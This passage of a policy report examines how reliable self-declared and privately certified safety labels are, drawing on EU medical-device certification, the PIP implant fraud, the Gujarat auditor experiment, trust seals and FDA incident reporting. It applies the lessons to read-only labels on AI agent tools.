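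Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous consumer products, counts the products that authorities have reported but not those they examined and found safe. A rise in alerts could therefore mean that products got worse, that authorities tested more of them, or that authorities got better at finding the dangerous ones.

Joint inspections of manufacturers have the same gap. Sjöåker reports on 30 inspections under a European project with 14 participating countries. The inspectors recorded no critical faults, 45 major ones and 172 minor ones, or about seven per manufacturer. Most were faults in how firms manage quality and follow up on their products. The 217 faults could come from all 30 firms with a few each or from a handful with dozens each.

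A sample can also err in the other direction. All ten of Machal's symptom checkers had a CE marking because Machal studied software certified as class I. Only one of Koldeweij's 74 calculators had one. Neither result is a fair estimate for medical apps in general.

| Study | Sample | How it was drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Drongelen and colleagues | 56 medical apps, found among 271 | From store categories and Dutch websites, without regard to suspicion | 64% with no CE marking found |
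| Koldeweij | 74 children's dose calculators | Every app that fitted, from a keyword search | 99% with no CE marking found |
| TGA | 1,568 samples from 957 mask entries | From a review of every mask on the register | 26% failed filtration, 34% fluid resistance |
| Machal | 10 symptom checkers | Hand-picked examples of class I software | All CE marked |

None of the first three picked out individual suspects, but of these, all except the Dutch survey started from a product that was already causing concern. The Dutch survey is therefore probably the best guide to medical apps as a whole, at least for 2018.

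### Privacy labels in app stores

The privacy labels in Apple's and Google's app stores are the labels most like MCP's hints. Each app's developer declares which data the app collects and shares, and the store shows that declaration to users.

In *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of the 20 most popular free apps and the 20 most popular paid ones. Three apps had no label because their developers had not filled in the form. Mozilla gave 16 of the other 37 its lowest grade, for large discrepancies, 15 a middle grade and 6 the best one. So 31 of the 37 apps with a label, or 84%, had a notable mismatch.

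Google reasonably objected that a company's privacy policy often covers many products, while the label describes a single app. For example, a policy may mention location data because the company's map app collects it, and the label on the company's calculator app could truthfully omit it. Mozilla's figure therefore measures disagreement between two documents, and some of the labels that disagree with a policy may be correct. The comparisons of tool descriptions with README files have the same weakness.

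*Lalaine* (2023), a study by Xiao and colleagues, compared the labels on 5,102 iPhone apps with the data the apps handled when they ran, and found many apps that collected data their labels left out. This method can show that a label is false regardless of the privacy policy. Many errors are honest, because developers often use other companies' components in their apps and may not know what data those components collect. Tool authors who use outside libraries have the same problem.

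A false privacy label may persuade someone to install an app, but it doesn't switch off a safeguard the way a false read-only label on a tool does. The phone still asks before the app uses the camera or the user's location.

### Bogus products with an Energy Star

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use little energy. For years, manufacturers could largely declare their own products qualified. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, set up four fictitious companies and submitted 20 made-up products for the label. The programme approved 15, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol, rejected two and did not respond about the other three.

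Unlike every other rate in this section, the 75% approval rate measures how often a false claim got past the programme, because all 20 claims in the test were false by design. It does not measure how many real claims were false. The share of labels that are false also depends on how many applicants lie, so a programme that approved every bogus product could still have few false labels if nearly all manufacturers were honest.

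The test estimates p, the chance of detection in the incentive formula, at the time of application. At most 5 of the 20 products were caught, so p was no higher than about 25% in this small trial, or 10% if the unanswered applications don't count as detections. Real manufacturers also faced some risk of discovery later, for instance by a competitor who tested the product.

From 2011, manufacturers had to have products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an outside body. That should stop bogus products like the petrol-driven alarm clock, because the laboratory needs a physical product to test. But the 2010 test can't serve as a baseline for how much the change improved real labels. Measuring that would require knowing how many genuine products fell short before 2011, or sending the new certifiers another batch of bogus ones.

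The same test would be easy to run on agent tools. A researcher could submit 20 harmless dummy servers with false read-only labels to a directory and count how many it accepted. The result would show how well the directory checks labels, which a survey of its existing labels cannot show on its own.

### Applying these rates to tools

None of these percentages is an estimate of the share of false tool labels, but some of the patterns probably carry over. One is that many makers declare nothing, even when they need nobody's permission, as with Koldeweij's dose calculators and the many unlabelled tools in the registry. A rule that only asks makers to label their tools would therefore leave many unlabelled, unless a host or directory refused tools without labels.

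In the mask review, the number of masks on the register rose more than elevenfold in about three months, when a listing suddenly became valuable and required little more than a declaration. Many of the new masks then failed. Tool labels could likewise become less accurate once popular hosts rely on them.

There are also reasons to expect fewer errors in tool labels. It is easier to tell whether a tool changes data than whether wrong information from an app could cause "serious deterioration" in someone's health, so developers should make fewer honest mistakes with `readOnlyHint` than with Rule 11. Copies of a software package are also identical, whereas only some masks in a batch may leak. This advantage doesn't extend to remote servers.

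A host also needs a different rate from the one that Yao and colleagues estimated. They began with destructive tools and asked how many had a label that would remove the dialog. A host sees the label first and needs to know how often a tool marked safe is really destructive. The two rates can differ a great deal. Take 1,000 invented tools, of which 200 are destructive:

| | Marked safe | Not marked safe | Total |
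|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Harmless | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Here 10% of destructive tools are marked safe, but only 4.8% of the tools marked safe are destructive (20 of 420). If developers also marked the other 400 harmless tools safe, that share would fall to 2.4% (20 of 820). Labelling more harmless tools correctly can therefore make the labels look more reliable even though the same 20 destructive tools are still marked safe.

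Even a low error rate adds up over a session. If 4.8% of safe labels are false and a user connects 20 tools marked safe, the chance that at least one is destructive is about 62%, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because authors tend to label a whole server the same way. False labels would then be concentrated in fewer sessions, with several in each.

Researchers could measure the rate directly by taking a random sample of tools marked safe in a registry and checking each one's code or behaviour. If 20 of 400 had false labels, the rate would be 5%, plus or minus roughly two percentage points. They should sample servers first and then one tool from each, since 400 tools from ten authors would mostly reflect the habits of those ten. They would also have to report results for the largest publisher separately, so that its many tools did not dominate the overall rate.

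## What happens when makers pay private bodies to certify them

Outside certification is the obvious alternative to self-declaration, but the company being checked usually hires and pays the certifier. In a field experiment in India, private auditors hired this way often reported that polluting factories were clean. Most of those false reports disappeared when someone other than the factory assigned and paid the auditors.

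### How a notified body gets its licence and its clients

To become a notified body, a company applies to a national authority for designation. Harmon, Haddow and Gilman (2015), in *New risks inadequately managed*, counted 76 notified bodies across the EU. Six were in Britain, where the medicines regulator approved, audited and inspected them.

Manufacturers can choose freely among the bodies with the right expertise, according to *Medical Device Apps* (Keutzer and Simonsson, 2020). The chosen body inspects the manufacturer's quality management system (its procedures for designing, making and checking products) and the device's technical documentation. For some highly critical or novel devices, a panel of outside experts must also examine the evidence.

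Letting manufacturers choose their certifier weakens the certifier's independence even if everyone is honest. Harmon and colleagues found that notified bodies differed in their standards, their competence and the evidence they expected, so a manufacturer could pick a less demanding one. A strict body would then lose clients to a lenient one. The old directives also left much to the certifier's judgement. The BMJ (2012) complained to a British parliamentary committee that notified bodies could decide how much clinical data even the riskiest devices needed.

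Outsiders have had trouble telling a strict certificate from a lenient one. The four-digit number beside a CE marking identifies the certifier but doesn't show how thorough its review was. The evidence that a manufacturer gives its notified body need not be public, according to *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients with failed metal hips. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier research, describes a team that asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the clinical data behind the approval and the name of the approving body. Only four supplied them.

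### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, TÜV also examined the design file for PIP's silicone implants and certified the design in March 2004. The file named a medical-grade gel made by Nusil. But according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, more than a year before TÜV certified the design.

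French government inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. By then, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. PIP's founder later received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

TÜV's auditors had checked the quality system and the design file, and had checked the purchasing department on visits between November 2004 and February 2009. A commercial court found that they announced their visits and never took an implant from the production line for analysis. They also did not compare the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. In 2004, PIP bought no Nusil gel but produced about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it.

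TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). It called the fraud "undetectable" in a statement quoted in AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). Its lawyers argued that to match gel to implants, TÜV would have had to find the orders for one gel among those for many raw materials, then account for old stock and cancelled orders. They also said that PIP's implants had ruptured at about the average rate for silicone implants between 2002 and 2007, and that complaints therefore gave no warning.

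French courts disagreed for a decade about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013 and awarded each woman in the case about $3,300. An appeal court reversed this ruling in 2015, finding that TÜV had no duty to take samples or test implants.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* that, under the old directive, a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations.

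The Cour de cassation applied this rule against TÜV in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that TÜV should have investigated further because it said it had checked PIP's raw-material records. The court threw out the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris for a new hearing.

In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a separate case. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) counts more than 13,000 plaintiffs, which would make the total at least €39 million. Three months later, the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the claims of many other plaintiffs, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

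The Cour de cassation reviewed the Aix judgment in May 2023 and agreed that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But it quashed part of the judgment because the appeal court had blamed TÜV for implants marked from April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at its audit in November 2004.

The threat of damages probably did little to make TÜV check more carefully in 2004, since the Aix order came more than 16 years later. Still, the PIP case is weaker evidence against maker-paid certification than it first appears. A government inspector who read the same files on announced visits might well have missed the gel too. The rulings depended on what TÜV had a duty to check, and they did not establish that its fee made it lenient.

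### The fake hip

In 2012, the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* investigated how notified bodies treat a prospective client. Undercover reporters invented a metal-on-metal hip implant based on a device that had been recalled worldwide. According to its file, tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. The reporters presented the implant to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

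The certifiers competed on price, speed and promised success rates. A certificate cost between €2,750 and €50,000, plus charges for annual checks. Few of the bodies would have insisted on a clinical study. A Slovak body offered to "cross the line" and advise on the application it would be assessing, and a Hungarian one said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, said it was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of patients".

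*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a sales meeting in Seoul where staff from ITC's partner company offered to effectively guarantee the hip access to the European market. One of them said, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

The hip's design was judged acceptable for use in patients, which is not the same as being certified. SGS, another certifier named in the story, replied that its technical review would have caught the problem, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. ITC maintained that it had complied with the law. The reporters mostly collected quotations and sales talk, so they learned more about how certifiers win business than about how often certifiers approve bad devices. The Energy Star test gave better evidence about approvals, because investigators submitted 20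 bogus products and counted how many were approved.

### Fewer bodies and stricter designation

Britain's health secretary promised action after the fake hip story. The number of notified bodies under the old directive fell from 75 to 58 over several years, according to Kyhlstedt. The Medical Devices Regulation then required all notified bodies to qualify again. The first did so in January 2019, and only 11 had qualified by February 2020. The European Commission counted 51 in December 2025, still about a third below the old peak.

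The Regulation also changed how authorities supervise the bodies and how the bodies supervise manufacturers:

| Weakness under the directives | Rule in the Regulation |
|---|---|
| One national authority could designate a body alone | A team with a Commission representative and experts from other member states joins the assessment |
| Certifiers could announce every visit | At least one unannounced audit every five years, with tests on a sample of products |
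| Manufacturers could shop around for a lenient body | No parallel applications for the same device, and bodies must tell each other about withdrawn ones |

An unannounced visit with product tests might well have exposed PIP. The Commission has proposed limiting such visits to suspicious cases, which would bring the rule close to the one in *Schmitt*. But PIP's clearest warning sign was in purchasing records that nobody outside the company had compared with its output.

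With fewer certifiers, manufacturers have less room to shop around, but the queue also tends to lengthen, which strengthens their incentive to claim class I. Manufacturers also still choose and pay the certifier.

Notified bodies may also continue to differ in strictness when they assess new technology. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies and found that no harmonised standards yet exist for AI medical devices. Without them, each notified body has to rely more on its own judgement, and a manufacturer has more reason to look for a body that will agree with it.

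### Devices approved first in Europe

If private certification is too lenient, devices that reach the market through it should cause more problems than devices that a government agency reviews first. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) compared the two groups by tracking safety alerts and recalls for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE marking between 2005 and 2010.

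Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 27% had an alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2).

Comparing Europe with the United States is a poor test of private against public review, because their rules differ as well as their reviewers. The FDA generally required more clinical evidence for risky devices, so a public agency applying the European rules might have approved the same products as Europe's private bodies did.

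Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister's *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (2014) examined ten heart and blood-vessel treatments and found that European approval came three to seven years before American approval. Hwang and colleagues suggested that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). The groups may also have contained different products, since a third of the 309 devices never received American approval during the study and all of those counted as EU-first.

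Public review also has critics. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device monitoring, notes that the US Institute of Medicine recommended abandoning the FDA's 510(k) route because it could not assure safety and effectiveness. Even the FDA's stricter premarket approval often relies on indirect measures of benefit.

European doctors may already discount the CE marking. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a researcher on the study cites data suggesting that European doctors wait for American trial results before recommending a new device. If buyers don't trust a certificate, it is worth less even to careful manufacturers.

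### Auditors assigned at random in Gujarat

A cleaner test would keep the law, the product and the assessors the same and change only the terms on which the assessors work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that came close to this, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India.

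Since 1996, a court order had required yearly audits of heavily polluting plants in Gujarat. Each plant in the study hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's water and air pollution, and report to the regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards, since auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

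Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

The researchers divided 473 plants at random. In the control group, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, four things changed:

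1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

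The threat from a 20% chance of a repeat visit grows each time an auditor falsifies readings. If an auditor does so on ten occasions, each with an independent 20% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check is about 89%.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with measured pollution under both arrangements. "Just under the limit" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

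| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported as legal, over the repeat measurements | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, as reported | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, as re-measured | 19% | 14% |

In the control group, auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only about 56% of the repeat readings were. Many of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, where they would look believable. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the cluster just under the limit didn't disappear.

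In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at an assigned plant than under the other arrangement, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants with assigned auditors than among control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants made the overall reduction look larger. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

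The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them remained over the limit. These plants also faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was slightly over. Accurate audits therefore seem to change behaviour mainly where someone acts on them.

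The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from removing the plant's control over payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing the work if nobody checked it. Repeat checks would be weaker if plants could still hire the most lenient firm, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all assigned auditors at once, so they had no randomised comparison.

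The reform's estimated gross cost was about $1,300 per plant and its estimated benefits were about $7,300, but both figures are tentative. Two years may also be too short to reveal every weakness. For example, the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Websites that bought trust seals

The law required the plants in Gujarat to be audited. When certification is voluntary, makers also decide whether to apply, and those with the most to hide may be especially keen to do so. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this pattern in TRUSTe, a privacy seal that cost websites up to $7,999 a year.

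Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Edelman sat on the company's advisory board. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on test computers to look for spyware. The study covered about half a million popular sites and also examined a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network.

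| Group | Sites | Share rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal. The pattern remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

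TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' self-assessments. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at a member site or revoke a seal. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That is compatible with Edelman's result, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still accept many bad ones.

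A better defence of TRUSTe is that it and SiteAdvisor measured different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Some of the 50 certified sites that SiteAdvisor rated untrustworthy may therefore have kept every promise the seal covered, though visitors probably assumed it covered more.

### The case for keeping outside assessors

Defenders of outside assessment can argue that the problem lies in the terms on which certifiers work, and that independent checks are still worth having. The evidence from Gujarat strongly supports this argument. The auditors there were still private firms, and many of the same firms became much more accurate once plants could no longer choose them and someone repeated their measurements.

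BBBOnLine gives some reason to think that payment by the maker doesn't always make certification unreliable. It charged up to $7,000 a year, much like TRUSTe, but examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants.

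It is harder to find someone with the power to change the terms. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. In Gujarat, a court had made audits compulsory, the regulator backed the new rules and the researchers raised the money for the central pool. The author of a free agent tool can decline a voluntary audit. A directory that requires an audit for listing could assign the assessor itself, but it would need to fund the work and might go easy on popular tools because they attract users.

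Repeat checks should at least be easier for tools than for implants. A second assessor can quickly reproduce a tool's effects, while some faults in a new hip implant's design appear only after years in patients.

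## What surveillance after sale finds

Some faults take years to appear, so manufacturers must keep monitoring a device after it goes on sale and report serious incidents. National authorities also inspect companies, test products and can order recalls. Both systems are better at finding faulty products than products in the wrong risk class, because a misclassified device can work well and never hurt anyone.

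### What manufacturers must do in each class

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires every medical device manufacturer to plan how it will collect and analyse experience with its device, and to write up the results. The device's risk class determines how often the manufacturer writes these reports and who reads them.

| Class | How often the manufacturer updates its report | Who sees it |
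|---|---|---|
| I | "When necessary" | The authority, if it asks |
| IIa | At least every two years | The notified body, and the authority if it asks |
| IIb | At least once a year | The notified body, and the authority if it asks |
| III | At least once a year | The notified body, which must review it, and the authority |

Implants in the lower classes get the same review as class III devices. According to Kyhlstedt, notified bodies also audit manufacturers of devices in class IIa and above every year. A company that wrongly places its app in plain class I avoids the audits and the regular reports, so it gets less outside scrutiny after the sale as well as before it.

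The duty to report serious incidents is the same in every class. A manufacturer normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident counts must report it anyway.

Suppose an insulin app recommends too high a dose and the patient ends up in hospital. The doctor can tell the authority, which informs the manufacturer. If the manufacturer agrees that the incident was serious, it files its own report, investigates and sends the authority its findings. If it disagrees, it has to explain why, and the authority can overrule it. But this all depends on someone connecting the hospital visit with the app, and the doctor may conclude that the patient injected too much.

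Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. They choose the expected rate and the method for detecting a rise, and if the app is in plain class I, no outsider has to read the documents that set these out.

Many manufacturers have done little more than wait for complaints. *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices* (Pane, Francisca and colleagues, 2019) found that few actively looked for problems in patient registries, health records or social networks. That was before the Regulation took effect. More recently, 23 of 45 notified bodies surveyed for the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) said that fewer than half of manufacturers carried out the clinical follow-up they had planned for class III devices and implants. Manufacturers of class I devices, whose plans notified bodies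 do not review, are unlikely to do better.

### What authorities can do, and how often they inspect

National authorities must plan their surveillance every year, check documents and product samples, and inspect companies, without warning if necessary. If a device poses an unacceptable risk, the authority must require the manufacturer to correct it, and can restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the device breaks the rules but poses no such risk, the authority first gives the manufacturer a reasonable period to comply.

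Authorities will often handle a wrong class under the milder procedure, as long as the device seems safe. According to Tandem Health, the Swedish inspectors who found its AI scribe in too low a class treated the error as minor. In the incentive formula, F (the manufacturer's loss if an authority catches the error) may then be little more than the cost of the certification the device should have had from the start.

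According to the European Commission, authorities now check more than eight times as many product samples as before the Regulation applied, but carry out about the same number of on-site inspections. Much of this evidence comes from a survey of authorities, which only 18 of 30 countries answered. Sample checks are also less useful than inspections for finding products in the wrong risk class, because a laboratory can establish that a mask leaks but not what its manufacturer intended it for.

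Inspectors usually find faults when they do visit. Finland's regulator, Fimea, says in *Report on joint inspections at EU level published* (2026) that every manufacturer had at least one fault in the 30 joint European inspections that Sjöåker described. The 217 faults therefore did not all come from a handful of bad firms.

The joint inspections took place over 17 months, at a rate of about 21 a year for Europe's roughly 38,000 medical technology companies. National authorities also run their own inspections. Even if the total were a hundred times the number of joint inspections, the average company would be inspected only about once every 18 years. Authorities choose targets by risk, so a company that claims class I may go even longer without an inspection.

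The Danish Medicines Agency's *Summary of the results of Member States' assessment and review* (2026) reports that Denmark increased the number of inspectors and inspections between 2022 and 2025. It gives no figures, so a manufacturer or a patient can't use it to work out the chance of detection. Every member state has to publish such a summary at least once every four years.

### Incidents that nobody reports

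People can report an incident only if they recognise that a device was involved and know whom to tell. In the European Commission's public consultation, 15 of 32 healthcare providers agreed that they knew how to report an incident with a medical device. For diagnostic tests, such as those on blood or tissue samples, none of 14 agreed. Only 3 of 46 said they were reporting more safety issues than in 2017.

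These are small groups of volunteers, and we can't tell from their answers what share of incidents goes unreported. But the answers do make it risky to treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety. Under the Regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents, but member states are only asked to encourage doctors and patients to do so. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2025) has called for an easier way for consumers to report incidents to authorities.

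Serious-incident reports from manufacturers rose by more than 20%, but corrective actions, such as recalls and safety fixes, rose by about 1%. The main text of the Commission's evaluation dates these changes to 2022–2024, while an annex dates them to 2017–2024. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) argues from these figures that more reporting does not automatically make products safer.

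That is a fair reading, since manufacturers must report even doubtful cases, and 23 of 170 told the Commission that some of their reports had turned out not to meet the criteria. But the figures would also fit a system in which authorities and manufacturers received more warnings and did not follow them up. Telling the two apart would require checking a sample of the reports that led to no action.

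### Reports the FDA kept out of its public database

In the United States, medical device manufacturers reported millions of incidents that doctors could not look up. Doctors and researchers search MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, for signs of danger. For about two decades, the agency also let some manufacturers report through a programme called alternative summary reporting. These manufacturers sent in private quarterly spreadsheets of common problems instead of filing a public report on each one, as Medical Device Network explains.

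The programme covered about 100 kinds of device, many of them implants, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Hidden FDA reports detail harm caused by scores of medical devices* (2019). Manufacturers still had to report deaths publicly. But Kaiser Health News' investigation *Hidden Harm*, which exposed the programme in March 2019, found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016.

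One of the devices was the surgical stapler. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon in Florida, saw one malfunction and surveyed leading surgeons. More than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Kwazneski did not know that stapler manufacturers had an exemption that let them report malfunctions out of public view. A surgeon who relied on MAUDE would therefore have seen fewer stapler malfunctions than the manufacturers had reported to the FDA.

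The FDA ended the programme and published the old reports in June 2019. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counts 5.7 million incidents, while the ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, counts more than 6 million reports. More than 350,000 of the reports concerned breast implants. The totals include malfunctions that hurt nobody, and a report does not prove that the device caused the problem.

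The manufacturers in this programme had reported the incidents to the regulator, but the people choosing staplers did not have that information. European law also lets manufacturers submit summary reports, if the authorities agree, for similar incidents that have a known cause or are common and well documented. How much doctors will learn from those summaries depends on the access they eventually get to the EU's device database.

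### Which signals reveal a wrong class

Most surveillance looks at how well a device works, not at the intended purpose that determines its class. The table compares the signals an authority might receive about a class I app that belongs in class IIa.

| Signal | What it reveals about quality | Does it reveal the wrong class? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The app may have harmed someone | Only if the investigator also checks its stated purpose |
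| Test of the app | It gives wrong results | Rarely |
| Inspection of the company's documents | Evidence or procedures are missing | Yes, if the inspector compares the purpose with the rules |
| Search of the device database | Nothing | Often, if the manufacturer describes the purpose honestly |
| Complaint from a competitor | Possibly a fault | Yes, if the competitor had to certify a similar app |

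The Regulation lists what an authority should consider when it evaluates a serious incident, including the cause, the severity of the harm and the chance that it will happen again. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not mention the device's class. An authority could therefore make the manufacturer correct a dosing error while the app stays in class I.

An authority can find wrong classes more effectively by looking for them directly. It could search the database for class I software whose description mentions doses or monitoring, then ask those manufacturers to justify the class. Elunurm's thesis, which examined the stated purposes of class I apps, suggests that one person can do much of this work. This search would miss a company that describes a dose recommendation as a "worked example", so someone would still have to try some of the apps.

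Notified bodies find wrong classes when manufacturers apply to them. Of 1,149 refused applications in the European Commission's figures, 148 (12.9%) had the wrong class or were wrong about whether the product was a medical device. Some of those classes may have been too high. This check also misses products falsely claimed to be plain class I, because that class requires no application.

The official procedures for settling doubtful classes are rarely used. Nine countries reported a total of 23 decisions on disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies under the Regulation, and nobody had used its EU-level procedures for classification disputes. The informal Helsinki procedure takes 347 days on average. During that time, a company could earn revenue from an app whose class is in doubt, unless an authority restricts sales first.

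### How late inspectors discovered the PIP fraud

French government inspectors discovered the PIP breast implant fraud more than seven years after it began. According to France's highest civil court, the notified body should have noticed the mismatch in PIP's records at an audit five years and four months before that discovery.

Faster incident reports might not have helped much in the early years. If TÜV's lawyers were right that PIP's implants ruptured at about the average rate until 2007, there was no unusual pattern to report. Reporting rules also depend on manufacturers being honest. Pane and colleagues write that the manufacturers of the PIP implants and of the metal hips that harmed patients did not respond adequately to the authorities about the problems.

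PIP's implants were in the right class, so this was a fault in the product. Inspectors similarly discovered that Tandem Health's scribe was in the wrong class by examining the company, without the scribe having to hurt anyone first.

Once an authority acts, the law sets some time limits. If one country bans a device because its manufacturer has not dealt with an unacceptable risk, the other countries and the Commission have two months to object. If none of them objects, every member state must impose a similar restriction. If one does, the Commission has until eight months after the original notification to decide, and if it doesn't decide by then, the ban counts as justified. The law does not limit how long an authority can take to notice the problem, and in PIP's case this took most of the time.

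### What became compulsory in EUDAMED in 2026

EUDAMED, the EU's device database, should make it easier to look for devices in the wrong class. Four of its six modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to HPRA's *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026). They cover companies, devices, notified bodies' certificates, and market surveillance by authorities. Manufacturers had registered 511,086 devices under the Regulation by July 2025, while registration was still voluntary.

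Devices that were on sale before 28 May and stayed on sale had to be in the database by 28 November 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A manufacturer that has sold its last units doesn't have to register them unless a safety problem arises later. Patients may therefore have older implants that aren't in the database.

The public can now look up devices and the companies behind them, but not inspection reports. Those go into the market surveillance module, which the Regulation opens to authorities and the Commission, with relevant findings passed to notified bodies. The public gets only the national summaries, such as Denmark's, so a patient who looks up a device can see that its manufacturer claims class I but not whether an inspector has questioned the claim.

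The module for incident reports was not among the four. The certifier DNV reported that the Commission expected it to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, and its use is expected to become compulsory by 2027, according to Medical Device Network's *Medtech manufacturers urged not to delay addressing EUDAMED mandates*. The consultancy DDReg says manufacturers continue to report incidents through national systems until the module is ready. Comparing incidents across Europe until then means combining records from many countries.

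### Four conditions for surveillance, applied to agent tools

Surveillance works only if people can identify the product, someone notices the harm, someone has a duty to report it, and someone has the power to withdraw the product. Agent tools only partly meet these conditions.

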